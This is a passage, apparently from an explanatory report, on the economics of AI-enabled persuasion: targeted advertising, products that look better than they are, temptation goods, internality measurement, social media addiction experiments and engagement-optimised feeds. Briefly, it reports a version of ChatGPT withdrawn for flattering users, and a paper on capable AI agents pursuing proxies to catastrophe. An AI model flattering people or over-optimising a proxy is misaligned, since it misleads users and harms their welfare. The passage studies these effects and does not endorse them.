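If targeting is banned, the seller returns to uniform advertising. Any uniform increase in valuations leads the monopolist to charge more than $50, so no uniform campaign can leave buyers better off than no advertising, judged by their initial valuations. A tax on advertising makes persuasion more expensive, so the seller does less of it, but still only to raise its own profit. Dai and Koh conclude that bans and taxes can reduce the harm to buyers but cannot raise their welfare above what it would be without advertising.

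This argument against bans is weaker if the seller currently controls the targeting. In the example, banning targeting would then take buyers from −$1,890 to $820, and banning all advertising would take them to $1,250.

Dai and Koh also work out a rule that would do better than a ban, though they treat it as a benchmark. The rule lets the seller target only people whose valuations fall within a band below some low price, and forbids it to raise anyone's valuation above that price. The seller can then use persuasion to sell more at the low price but not to charge more. The regulator sets the limits so that the seller earns exactly what it would without advertising. To do this, the regulator would have to know what each person would have paid before any persuasion, which is hard to find out afterwards.

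### What would count as evidence for this model?

The results depend heavily on the assumption that there is one seller, who charges everyone the same price. A competitor could undercut an $82 product that most of its buyers originally valued at much less, unless the persuasion worked only for one brand. And if the seller could charge each person a different price, it could take all of the buyers' surplus without any persuasion. Dai and Koh defend the single price by arguing that personalised prices are still fairly rare, even online.

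They also assume that the designer knows every buyer's valuation and can move it to an exact figure. No firm can do this, and they describe their analysis as a limiting case that advertising may approach as it becomes more precise. Their assumption about costs implies that the people closest to buying are the cheapest to persuade. They show that the seller's plan looks similar when some people are more suggestible than others, except that the most suggestible then buy even if they started with little interest.

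The model predicts that if a seller targets in this way, most of its customers will value the product at almost exactly its price. In the example, raising the price from $82 to $83 would lose the seller about 65 of its 82 buyers, compared with about one under uniform advertising. Real targeting is less exact, so the drop would be smaller, but a firm that randomly varied its price should still find an unusually large group of customers who are close to not buying.

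Such a test would show that the seller had targeted people, but not how much they had lost. Measuring the loss would require knowing their initial valuations, perhaps from a randomly chosen group that never saw the advertising. Dai and Koh are also developing a way to calculate the lowest level buyers' welfare could have reached, using demand, prices, total advertising spending and a limit on how easily advertising can sway people.

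### Products that look better than they are

In Dai and Koh's model, knowing that the seller was targeting them would not help buyers, because their valuations would still change. Knowledge matters much more in the model of "glossiness" that *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents. The user in that model wants a good product throughout, so there is no dispute over which tastes should count.

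A platform has several products, each either good or bad. It offers the user one at a time, at a price, and she learns about a product by using it. Only bad products produce bad news, which eventually arrives at some average rate, and once it does she knows for certain that the product is bad. But some bad products start out with a gloss that hides the bad news until the gloss fades. It fades at a rate that Acemoglu and colleagues call ρ (rho), so if ρ is 2 per year, the gloss lasts six months on average.

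Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games such as Candy Crush, which attract players with polished graphics and often let them succeed early. An earlier version of the work, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), also mentions credit cards and subscriptions with immediate benefits and delayed costs.

The user knows that some bad products are glossy, and she takes this into account when she hears no bad news. Still, the longer she goes without bad news, the more confident she becomes that the product is good. The platform charges her exactly what she expects the product to be worth, so its revenue depends on her confidence.

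Before AI, the platform knows no more than the user does. It offers the product she thinks most likely to be good, and moves on to the next if bad news arrives. Her expectations are right on average and she pays exactly what she expects the product to be worth, so her average gain is zero. With AI, the platform can learn from similar users which products are glossy for someone like her, though it still has no direct information about quality. Her only mistake is that she doesn't realise the platform knows which products are glossy, so she learns nothing from what it offers.

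Suppose a month of a good language app is worth $10 to a buyer and a month of a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks each of two apps has a 60% chance of being good, so the platform can charge $6 for either. Half of all bad apps start out glossy, and no good ones do. The platform finds that the first app isn't glossy, which raises its chance of being good to 75%. The second app is glossy, so it must be bad.

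If the platform offers the first app, she pays $6 for something worth $7.50 on average. If it offers the second, she pays $6 for something worth nothing, and the price rises over the following months as she hears no bad news and becomes more confident.

Which app earns the platform more depends on how long the gloss lasts. The first app has a 25% chance of being bad, and if it is, bad news could arrive at any time. The second is certainly bad, but no bad news can arrive until the gloss fades. If that takes years, the second app is the safer source of income. If it takes days, the user will probably soon find out that the second app is bad, so the platform does better by offering the first.

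This trade-off explains why Acemoglu and colleagues find that AI helps the user when gloss fades quickly and harms her when it lasts. The platform's profit rises in both cases, but when gloss lasts, it rises by less than the user loses. The proofs show that in every case some rate of fading is fast enough for AI to help the user and some rate is slow enough for it to harm her. They don't cover the rates in between or show which rate is typical of real products.

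The harm also grows with the number of products, because a wider choice gives the platform more chances to find something glossy. In ordinary economic theory, a wider choice can't hurt a rational buyer. If each product has a 50% chance of being good and half of the bad ones are glossy, a platform with five products has a 76% chance of having at least one glossy product, and one with 20 has a 99.7% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products increases the harm when gloss lasts long, there are already enough products, and the user has similar expectations of all of them. If she had good reason to think that one product was much better than the rest, offering a glossy alternative would be less profitable.

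### How much depends on the user's mistake?

If the user knew what the platform knew, she could treat its offers as evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in one simple equilibrium she would then take any offer other than the product she thinks best as a sign of manipulation, so the platform couldn't use its information at all. This would protect her from lasting gloss, but she would also lose the better recommendations she would have received when gloss fades quickly. Making people suspicious of every recommendation could therefore do harm as well as good.

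Acemoglu and colleagues say that their results still hold if the platform estimates gloss imperfectly, or if good products can be glossy too, as long as bad ones are glossy more often. Their assumption that the user has no other sources of information seems more important. She has no reviews, refunds or rival platforms, any of which might help her discover a bad product sooner. Reviews would help less if most people wrote them in the first week, while the product still looked good.

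To test the model, researchers would need to measure how long gloss lasts. They can't do this from sales data, because a glossy product sells well until users find out that it is worse than it seemed. They could instead randomly assign people either the products a platform's system favours or the ones they would otherwise have chosen, and follow both groups for a year. If the system exploits lasting gloss, its recommendations should look at least as good as the alternatives at first and worse by the end. To test the assumption about users, researchers could tell a random half of them that the platform can predict which products will seem better than they are. If the warning had no effect, either users already knew this or they didn't know how to use the information.

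### When people know what tempts them

Some people know that a product is bad for them and still find it hard to resist. *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) models how data about shoppers affects such people. In the model, everyone wants some normal good, such as music or clothing. Weak-willed people are also drawn to a temptation good, which harms them if they buy it and takes effort to refuse. An advertisement for it therefore hurts them whether or not they buy, whereas strong-willed people can ignore it.

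Data helps sellers of both normal goods and temptation goods. If nobody shares any, firms advertise more or less blindly, so many people never hear about normal goods they would like, such as music, and temptation goods reach fewer of the people who can't resist them. If everybody shares data, people find normal goods more easily, but sellers of temptation goods can pick out the most vulnerable customers and charge each one the most that person would pay. Sharing all data gives the highest total welfare when self-control problems are mild, but sharing none is better when they are severe. The gap between strong-willed and weak-willed people is always widest under full sharing.

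Letting people choose whether to share their data gives the best result for problems of intermediate severity, but it protects the most vulnerable people less than one might expect. A seller can't tell apart the people who refuse to share. Strong-willed and mildly tempted people all agree to share, so those who refuse are mostly the easiest to tempt, and the seller may find it worthwhile to advertise to all of them. If refusing then protects them no better than sharing would, they may as well share their data too.

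Liu and colleagues set the model's parameters using e-commerce revenue and advertising costs from 2021 and evidence on the effects of European privacy law. They found three possible outcomes, depending on what people expect others to do. Total welfare was 16.6% higher when everyone shared data than when the fewest people did, but the gap between strong-willed and weak-willed people was 11.3% wider. These figures depend on the model's structure and assumptions. One assumption is that consumers ultimately own the firms, so money spent on temptation goods is not itself a loss to society.

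The model also assumes that weak-willed people know their weakness, since otherwise they would have no reason to hide it. It leaves out people who don't know, and privacy choices would probably protect them even less. In a revised summary, Liu and colleagues describe the main danger as predatory lending. Researchers could test the model's central claim fairly directly in that market by checking whether people who share their data receive more offers of expensive loans, whether those offers go mainly to people who have borrowed impulsively before, and whether the same people would pay to stop receiving them.

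## How do economists measure buying that people do not endorse?

A borrower might accept every loan a lender offers, yet also be willing to pay to stop the offers. These choices conflict, but the lender's records contain only the borrowing. To estimate how much the borrowing harms her, economists compare the benefit she acts on when she borrows with the benefit she would act on if she knew all the facts or decided in advance. The difference is called an internality, and with some assumptions economists can estimate its value in money.

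### The gap and what it costs

Suppose a woman uses a free video app for x hours a day. Let a(x) be the marginal benefit she acts on, meaning the value she places on a little more viewing at the moment of choice, compared with whatever else she could do with the time. Let w(x) be the marginal benefit that counts for her welfare. The internality is the gap between them:

g(x) = a(x) − w(x).

She keeps watching until a(x) equals the price, which is zero here, but she would do best to stop when w(x) equals the price. She therefore uses the app too much if the gap is positive and too little if it is negative. For example, a shopper who overlooks a product's savings has a negative gap and buys too little of it.

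Say that w(x) is 2 − x dollars an hour, and that temptation adds $1 to every hour. By the standard that counts, she should stop after two hours. She acts on 3 − x, so she stops after three. At the start of the third hour, watching a little longer costs her almost nothing, and by the end it costs her at the rate of a full dollar an hour. The average is half the gap, so the extra hour costs her 50 cents. When demand is a straight line and the gap is the same for every hour,

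loss = ½ × gap × excess hours.

If marginal benefit falls by k dollars with each hour of use, people use the product for g/k hours too many, and the loss is g²/(2k) dollars. Doubling the gap g therefore quadruples the loss. A small temptation causes little loss because the extra hours are almost worth having.

| Temptation per hour | Hours a day | Daily surplus inferred from behaviour | Daily surplus that counts |
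|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $1 | 3 | $4.50 | $1.50 |
| $2 | 4 | $8.00 | $0 |
| $3 | 5 | $12.50 | −$2.50 |

Suppose the company retrains its recommendation system and she watches three hours instead of two. If every hour of video has become $1 better, her surplus rises from $2 to $4.50. If the videos have only become harder to stop watching, her surplus falls to $1.50.

Overuse also does not necessarily cause net harm. With a temptation of $1, she watches an hour too long each day but is still better off than she would be without the app. The app becomes worthless to her only when the temptation reaches $2.

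### Why plans and actions differ

One source of the gap is present bias. Economists usually describe it with the beta-delta model, which David Laibson popularised in 1997. In this model, a person deciding today maximises

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀ is her well-being today, u₁ her well-being tomorrow, and so on. The discount factor δ (delta) makes each day count slightly less than the one before. The factor β (beta), which is below 1 for someone with present bias, makes every future day count less than today.

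Suppose another hour of videos tonight would give her pleasure worth b and leave her tired tomorrow, which would lower her utility by c. If she decides a day ahead, both effects lie in the future, so she compares βδb with βδ²c. The β cancels out, and she plans to watch only if b is greater than δc. When tonight comes, only the tiredness lies in the future, so she watches if b is greater than βδc. This condition is easier to satisfy because β is less than 1.

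With b = $3, c = $4, β = 0.7 and δ close to 1, she plans not to watch, because $3 is less than $4. In the evening she counts the tiredness as only $2.80, so she watches, even though she has learned nothing new since making the plan. If the plan is the right standard, the gap is (1 − β)δc, or about $1.20.

Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. Someone with a low δ and a β of 1 gives little weight to later consequences both when she plans and when she acts, so she plans to watch and then does. Some models of platform use describe a similar conflict between an impulsive system and a deliberate one.

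People's behaviour shows the benefit they act on, but economists need other evidence to measure the benefit that counts towards welfare. They have looked at experts' choices, at what shoppers choose after someone corrects their mistakes, and at people's efforts to restrain themselves.

### What pharmacists buy

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same active ingredient and dose. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) asked in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* whether people who know a lot about painkillers pay the extra $4.30. If the Bayer name is truly worth only $1 to a shopper, perhaps because it reassures her, she loses $3.30 by paying the extra $4.30.

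The researchers matched the purchases that American households scanned at home between 2004 and 2011 with surveys of their occupations and knowledge. On average, respondents identified the active ingredient in 59% of the headache remedies they were asked about, while pharmacists identified it in 89%. National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache remedy purchases but only 9% of pharmacists'.

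Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared households with similar incomes and demographics that shopped at the same chain, in the same area and quarter of the year. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. Registered nurses bought more store brands than lawyers, who have more schooling and higher pay. Free samples at work don't seem to explain the pattern, since it also appeared among people who no longer worked.

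Experts avoided national brands more for some products than for others. Chefs bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average household. But across 241 types of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying the national brand by only about 2% on average. If chefs also pay more for a branded soup, other people who do so are probably not making much of a mistake.

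Bronnenberg and colleagues then estimated what would happen if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and physicians do. At current prices, spending would fall by 14%, and consumer surplus would rise by 4% of spending, or roughly $110 million a year. Surplus rises by less than spending falls because, in their model, even experts get some value from the brand. If prices also adjusted, the gain would be about 15% of spending. The researchers regard these welfare figures as illustrations because the model makes strong assumptions about how firms set prices.

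The comparison assumes that experts and other buyers benefit equally from a brand, which may not be true. If believing in Bayer makes the tablets relieve pain better, an ordinary buyer gets a benefit that a sceptical pharmacist doesn't. The comparison would then overstate the buyer's mistake, and telling her that the store brand contains the same drug could make her worse off. Differences in taste could bias the estimate in the other direction. If health professionals care more than most people about the quality of medicine, comparing other shoppers with them would understate those shoppers' mistakes.

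The method also needs experts who face the same choice as everyone else. Pharmacists and their customers choose between the same two bottles of aspirin, but it is much less clear who could be the expert for a video feed that a system assembles for one person.

### What shoppers buy after a correction

Researchers can avoid relying on experts by correcting people's mistakes and observing how their choices change. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) did this with light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs use about a quarter of the electricity of traditional incandescent bulbs and last much longer, but in 2010 Americans had put them in only 28% of the sockets that could take them. People may have disliked the light or not realised how much money they could save.

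In the experiment, researchers gave 1,533 American adults $10 each to spend on either one compact fluorescent bulb or four incandescent ones. Either package normally cost about $4. Each person in the main groups made 15 choices at different prices, read some information, and then made 15 more. The researchers picked one of the 30 choices at random and carried it out, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. A randomly chosen group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity. A control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

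The cost information raised the share of people choosing the fluorescent bulb at equal prices by 12 percentage points, to about 77%. It also raised what they would pay for that bulb, relative to the alternative, by an average of $2.30. If the information corrected people's mistakes and had no other effect, they had previously undervalued the bulb by that amount, so the gap here is negative and people were buying too few.

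A subsidy's effect on welfare depends on how much the people whose choice it changes undervalue the product. A $1 subsidy would sway people who, on average, valued fluorescent bulbs at about 50 cents less than incandescent ones. They undervalued fluorescent bulbs by $2.11, so each would gain about $1.61 by switching. The best subsidy that Allcott and Taubinsky considered was $3, which raised welfare by 26 cents per package sold. Banning incandescent bulbs lowered welfare by 44 cents per package, because many people still strongly preferred them after learning the costs.

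A change in total sales would have been a poor guide to the size of these mistakes. Near the usual price, the information raised the fluorescent bulb's share as much as a 94-cent price cut would have, but people at that price had undervalued the bulb by $2.11. In a more extreme case, if some people overvalue a product and others undervalue it, correcting them may change who buys it without changing how many are sold.

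The estimate depends on the assumption that the information only corrected mistakes. Participants may have chosen the fluorescent bulb to please the researchers, so some also read about its drawbacks, mercury and a slow warm-up. The effect was about the same for them. In a separate experiment at a home improvement retailer, however, the information had no statistically significant effect on sales. Shoppers there may have already had other information or paid less attention to what they were told.

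Buyers may also keep making other mistakes after they are informed. Surprisingly many participants valued the two packages almost equally even after reading about a $40 saving. Perhaps they expected to break or lose the bulb. But if they were still mistakenly ignoring future savings, Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that the ban would raise welfare by $1.22 per package instead of lowering it.

### What people do to restrain themselves

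Information does little to help someone who already knows that watching will leave her tired tomorrow and watches anyway. But if she expects this, she may want a commitment device, such as a screen-time limit. A person who trusts her later choices has little reason to restrict them, so demand for such devices is evidence of a self-control problem.

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020. Participants installed an app that measured how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. This measure covers more than social media, because browsers have many other uses.

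The researchers count all of it as social media use, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. Asked about their phones in general, 42% said they used them the right amount, and almost everyone else said they used them too much.

The experiment offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with people who received no offer. Much of that time was evidently worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. After the payments stopped, they spent 19 minutes a day less on these apps over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit.

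Separately, a random 60% of participants could set daily limits on their apps. New limits took effect the next day. Some versions of the feature let people override a limit immediately, while others made them wait or allowed no override. Participants were not paid to set limits, but 89% set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

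Allcott and colleagues combined results from the two treatments to estimate the gap. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced daily use by 56 minutes, and the limits reduced it by 24 minutes in their first three weeks. With a straight demand curve, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect as the limits. That is the gap if the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, but the gap is larger if they removed only part of the temptation. The researchers' other methods gave figures between about $1 and $3.

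Habit increases the long-run effect of self-control problems. In the model, using the apps for an extra minute a day over three weeks leads to about a third of a minute more a day over the next three. The model estimates that without any self-control problems, people would eventually use these apps for 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%. The claim that self-control problems cause nearly a third of social media use comes from this estimate. The limits tested in the experiment never reduced use by that much. Their effect also shrank slightly over time, although the model predicts that it should have grown as habits weakened.

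Participants also vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a later summary, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

### How large is the loss?

The triangle formula converts these estimates into a dollar loss. Half of $1.09 an hour, multiplied by 24 minutes of excess use a day, is about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that participants gave up to keep the limits, which gives the calculation some support. Allcott and colleagues scale the $4.62 to a full year and 254 million American social media users, and estimate a loss of about $20.3 billion a year.

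That comes to about $80 per user. The same summary reports estimates, from its authors and others, that individual platforms give Americans from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. By these estimates, people lose a substantial amount by overusing social media but gain more than that from having it, like the woman in the second row of the table.

The comparison is rough. The loss covers only the 24 minutes and leaves out the further use that builds up through habit, because the experiment could not show whether the habit makes people better or worse off. The surplus figures rest partly on deactivation studies, which pay people to leave a platform. Someone may demand a high price mainly because her friends are staying. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Bursztyn and others in which the welfare effect of social media turned negative once it included the harm to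 people who don't use it.

The experiment's results also may not apply to everyone. It took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people had more free time, although participants' feelings about their phone use were similar to those they reported for 2019. The participants were volunteers, and adjusting the sample to resemble American adults made the estimated problem larger. The surveys guided people through setting limits, and fewer would probably have set them without that help. People with limits spent some of the time they saved, about 12 minutes a day, on other phone apps. The study included nobody under 18, and short videos have become far more common since 2020.

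The experiment's main limitation for judging AI is that it did not change what the apps showed, so we can't tell how much of the $1.09 comes from recommendation systems and how much would exist with any entertaining app. Allcott and colleagues draw the relevant distinction between features people would choose in advance to have and those they would choose in advance to avoid. Both kinds can increase the time people spend.

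### Should the plan outrank the impulse?

All these figures treat one set of choices as the standard for judging another. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for when economists may do this. The rule is based on all the choices a person would make under different conditions. Roughly, one option is better for her than another if she never picks the second when the first is available. If her choice between them varies, for instance with the time of day, the rule doesn't rank them.

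An economist can then set aside suspect choices, those for which there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options or processed information about them badly. The remaining choices may be consistent with each other. Allcott and Taubinsky apply this rule to light bulbs by treating choices made without the cost information as suspect. If a shopper chooses differently after reading it, only her later choice counts.

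This works well for mistakes about facts. A shopper who pays $4.30 extra for Bayer because she thinks it contains a stronger drug is wrong about what is in the bottle. It works less well for the woman with the video app, who knows what the videos are like and how tired she will be. Her plan conflicts with what she does in the evening, but the conflict alone doesn't show which choice is the mistake. Without further evidence that temptation interferes with her judgement, Bernheim and Rangel's rule counts both choices and doesn't rank one above the other.

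The experiment measures how much people's plans differ from the standard they act on in the evening, but the size of the loss doesn't show which standard to use. Judged by people's plans, the 24 minutes of excess use cost them 22 cents a day. Judged by the evening standard, losing those minutes would also cost them 22 cents, because the demand curves are parallel lines and the triangles that measure the two losses are the same size.

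Robert Sugden, Kahneman's co-author on experienced utility, objects to giving the plan priority. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in 2016 that behavioural economists imagine a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychology distorts. They saw no good reason to think such an agent exists. On this view, someone who plans to watch for two hours and watches for three wanted different things at different times, and an economist who calls the plan her true preference is favouring one want over the other. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want.

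In reply to the 2016 article, Daniel Hausman argued that economists can correct for errors in people's preferences without assuming that people have an inner rational agent. This seems right about aspirin, because to say that a shopper has made a mistake, we need to know only that she wants pain relief and has a false belief about how to get it. His argument is less helpful in cases of self-control, where there may be no false belief to correct.

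Another reply is that the economists did not impose their own standard, because participants in the phone experiment chose their own limits and gave up money to keep them. But people set those limits while planning, and the dispute is about whether to favour that standpoint. The limits would have cut their earlier use by an average of 53 minutes a day across all apps, but actual use of the six main apps fell by 22 minutes a day, mainly because people postponed the limits when they reached them. Before the experiment, only about 5% of the volunteers used an app to restrict their phone use.

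People's later judgments also matter, because by then they are neither planning nor tempted. Allcott and colleagues found that people with access to limits were more likely than others to say that their phones made their lives better, and reported a smaller difference between their actual and ideal use. These findings support the plan only modestly, because the limits had no statistically significant effect on overall well-being, and people who have tried to restrain themselves may be inclined to say that the effort was worthwhile.

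Participants also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after the researchers had reminded them of their past use. This factual error casts more doubt on a person's judgment when planning than on the same person's judgment when later picking up the phone. It could still matter for welfare, since people who underestimate their future use will set too few limits.

Comparing the different versions of the limits could provide better evidence. Some participants could override a limit immediately, and others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes. If a two-minute wait makes most people put the phone down, the impulse to continue is probably too brief and too sensitive to circumstances to deserve the same weight as the plan. If they wait 20 minutes and then keep watching, Sugden's description of them looks more accurate. Allcott and colleagues were still working on that comparison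 in June 2026.

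## When does optimising engagement or sales move away from what people want?

The phone experiment didn't change the apps, but companies constantly change theirs and keep the changes that raise engagement. Whether users gain depends largely on which changes raise engagement at the lowest cost to the company.

A proxy such as sales is a good guide to welfare as long as the changes that raise it also raise welfare, and it fails once the cheapest remaining way to raise it does not. Suppose a shop wants to sell more lamps. Correcting the wrong height in its listing costs nothing and helps both the shop and its customers. A better bulb would also sell more lamps, but it would add $3 to the cost of each one. Once the shop has fixed its listings, the cheapest way left to sell more may be a more flattering photograph. AI probably makes sellers of goods like lamps reach this point sooner, because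 it makes photographs and wording much cheaper but does little to reduce the cost of a better bulb.

Researchers have studied the same problem as Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the measure plus a discrepancy, and examines how the goal changes as someone selects for ever higher values of the measure. The goal keeps rising in some cases and falls in others. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values compared with the goal.

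A company might test 10,000 versions of a feed and keep the one with the longest sessions. The winner is probably a much better feed if huge improvements in quality are more common than huge increases in compulsive pull, but probably just very hard to stop using if they are rarer. The second outcome is possible even if better feeds have longer sessions on average across all 10,000 versions, so a positive correlation between quality and session length in ordinary data is weak evidence about the version that an intensive search will pick.

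Stronger optimisation can therefore produce worse results than weaker optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves an extreme version of this for AI agents that pursue an imperfect proxy. An agent of limited ability can improve on the present situation, but a sufficiently capable one causes a catastrophe. The product pictures that became less suitable over five rounds of training on clicks are a mild example.

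### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how this can happen on a feed of posts or videos. Two systems control the user's decisions. The deliberate system considers what the whole session is worth, while the impulsive system reacts only to the latest item. Present bias is one possible source of this conflict. Four numbers describe the session:

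- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate system still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. They call this moreishness, as with potato chips.

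At first the deliberate system favours staying. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. This part of the session therefore lasts 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative.

Then the deliberate system has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items on average. They are worth nothing to the deliberate system, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the two parts together gives

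expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The deliberate system also decides whether to open the app in the first place. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away.

Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9. The deliberate system then wants ten items on average, each worth 0.5 more than the alternative, so utility is 5 if nothing appeals to the impulsive system. The third column below shows what happens as the company makes the feed more moreish. The last column shows utility if sessions grow by the same amount because the content holds the deliberate system's interest for longer instead, with p staying at 0.

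| Items per session | p in the moreish feed | Utility, moreish feed | Utility, feed with longer span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 1 | 7 |
| 15 | 5/6 | 0 | 7.5 |

As p rises to 5/6, sessions become 50% longer and the user's benefit falls to zero. If p rises further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. The company can't detect this from session length, because it peaks just before she leaves. The researchers compare her to people who use a platform heavily and then announce that they are deleting their accounts.

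A company that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 can't tell whether utility has fallen to 1 or risen to 7. Recording the length of every session, instead of just the average, may not help either, because in this model swapping the values of p and q can change utility without changing the distribution of session lengths. If v is 3, for example, a feed with a p of 0.8 and a q of 0.9 gives a utility of 16, while a feed with a p of 0.9 and a q of 0.8 gives a utility of 1.

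### When engagement is a good guide

Moreishness is not always bad, because people often enjoy the things they find hard to stop watching. Suppose that each increase in p also raises the value of an item, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Utility then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and sessions grow from 10 items to 11. Raising p further lowers utility, and a company that kept raising it until sessions stopped growing, at about 18.6 items, would reduce utility to zero.

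Engagement can also be a poor guide to what people want when the impulsive system plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap might watch an average of two clear videos, each worth 6 to her, or ten rambling ones, each worth 1.5. With W still at 1, the clear videos give her a utility of 10 and the rambling ones give her 5, but her sessions with the rambling ones are five times as long. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it either is more moreish than the best content or, like the rambling videos, has a longer span and a lower value.

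They also show that optimising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreishness p never exceeds 0.05, every value v is within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best feed for the user has sessions of ten items, then the most engaging feed gives her at most 0.48 less utility than the best one. These conditions may roughly hold for a reference library, but that seems much less likely for a platform that can choose from millions of videos.

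The utility formula behind these results counts only what the deliberate system values, so it gives no weight to the impulsive system's enjoyment of the extra items in a moreish session. Someone who shares Sugden's doubts about ranking plans above impulses would say the formula overstates the loss. The model also assumes that the mix of content stays the same throughout a session and that using the app doesn't form a habit.

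### A mistaken model or a profit motive?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users as well off as possible. It still goes wrong because it can observe how long people stay but not how much they benefit. If it assumes that people stay because they are benefiting, it will try to lengthen sessions. They compare the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of chips when the guests were hoping that someone would take the bowl away. A charity that re-ranked users' feeds with a browser add-on would make the same mistake if it learned only from what people click and watch.

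A profit motive can also produce the same feed. A company that sells advertising may know that its feed is moreish and keep it that way because 14 items carry more advertisements than 10.

The two causes differ in what the company would do if it had reliable figures for its users' utility. If its only problem was a mistaken model, it would change the feed. If it was profiting from the gap between engagement and utility, it would change the feed only if its users' losses eventually cost it money. Better measurement would solve the first problem, but the second also requires different incentives. Most companies probably have some of both, since a firm has little reason to look for a mistake that makes it money. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days of releasing it, which suggests that misleading measurements were at least part of the cause.

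### Why not recommend only what is good for people?

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) explains why a well-meaning company often can't fix its mistake by ignoring clicks and recommending whatever benefits people most. One author once ordered "Lawrence of Arabia", a film almost four hours long, from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

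In their model, each item has enrichment, which is the value a person gets from consuming it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. This model describes what people pick, including things they could do away from the platform, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues study how long people stay.

Suppose someone gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75. The options below are based on examples from Anwar and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

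| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 8 | 7.25 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | −2 | 9 | 6.25 |
| Studying for an exam (off the platform) | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If her alternative is gambling, recommending the lecture is useless, because she will ignore it and gamble. A system that maximises clicks would offer the cat video, which at least keeps her from gambling. The best recommendation is the science show, which is tempting enough to do the same and gives her an enrichment of 5. But if her alternative is studying, the science show harms her by drawing her away from something better. The platform should then recommend the lecture, which she will turn down to study, or nothing.

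Adding an option can also make her worse off. If the platform offers both the science show and the cat video, she picks the cat video. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their own model and find a similar harm from offering more choices, since each additional thumbnail is another chance to trigger the impulsive system.

Anwar and colleagues propose recommending the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, counting what the person will do if she turns it down. They prove that this is the best strategy if the platform knows everything except which alternative she has at that moment. In practice, the platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. The researchers do this by combining ratings with choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. The platform also needs to know how good people's alternatives are, and the researchers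 suggest using short surveys to find out.

They tested the method on data from MovieLens, a website where about 201,000 people have given films 32 million ratings. Their recommender gave simulated viewers more enrichment over 50 rounds than one based on ratings or one based on clicks. This is weak evidence that it would help real viewers. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so the researchers generated that information. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings, and they programmed the simulated viewers to choose exactly according to the model. The test shows that the method can work if the model is right, but testing the model would require observing how real people respond to recommendations.

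Another set of simulations used 1,000 invented users. When the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, recommending whatever people would click on did better than recommending the most enriching items, because it kept people away from worse alternatives, as the cat video does in the gambling example.

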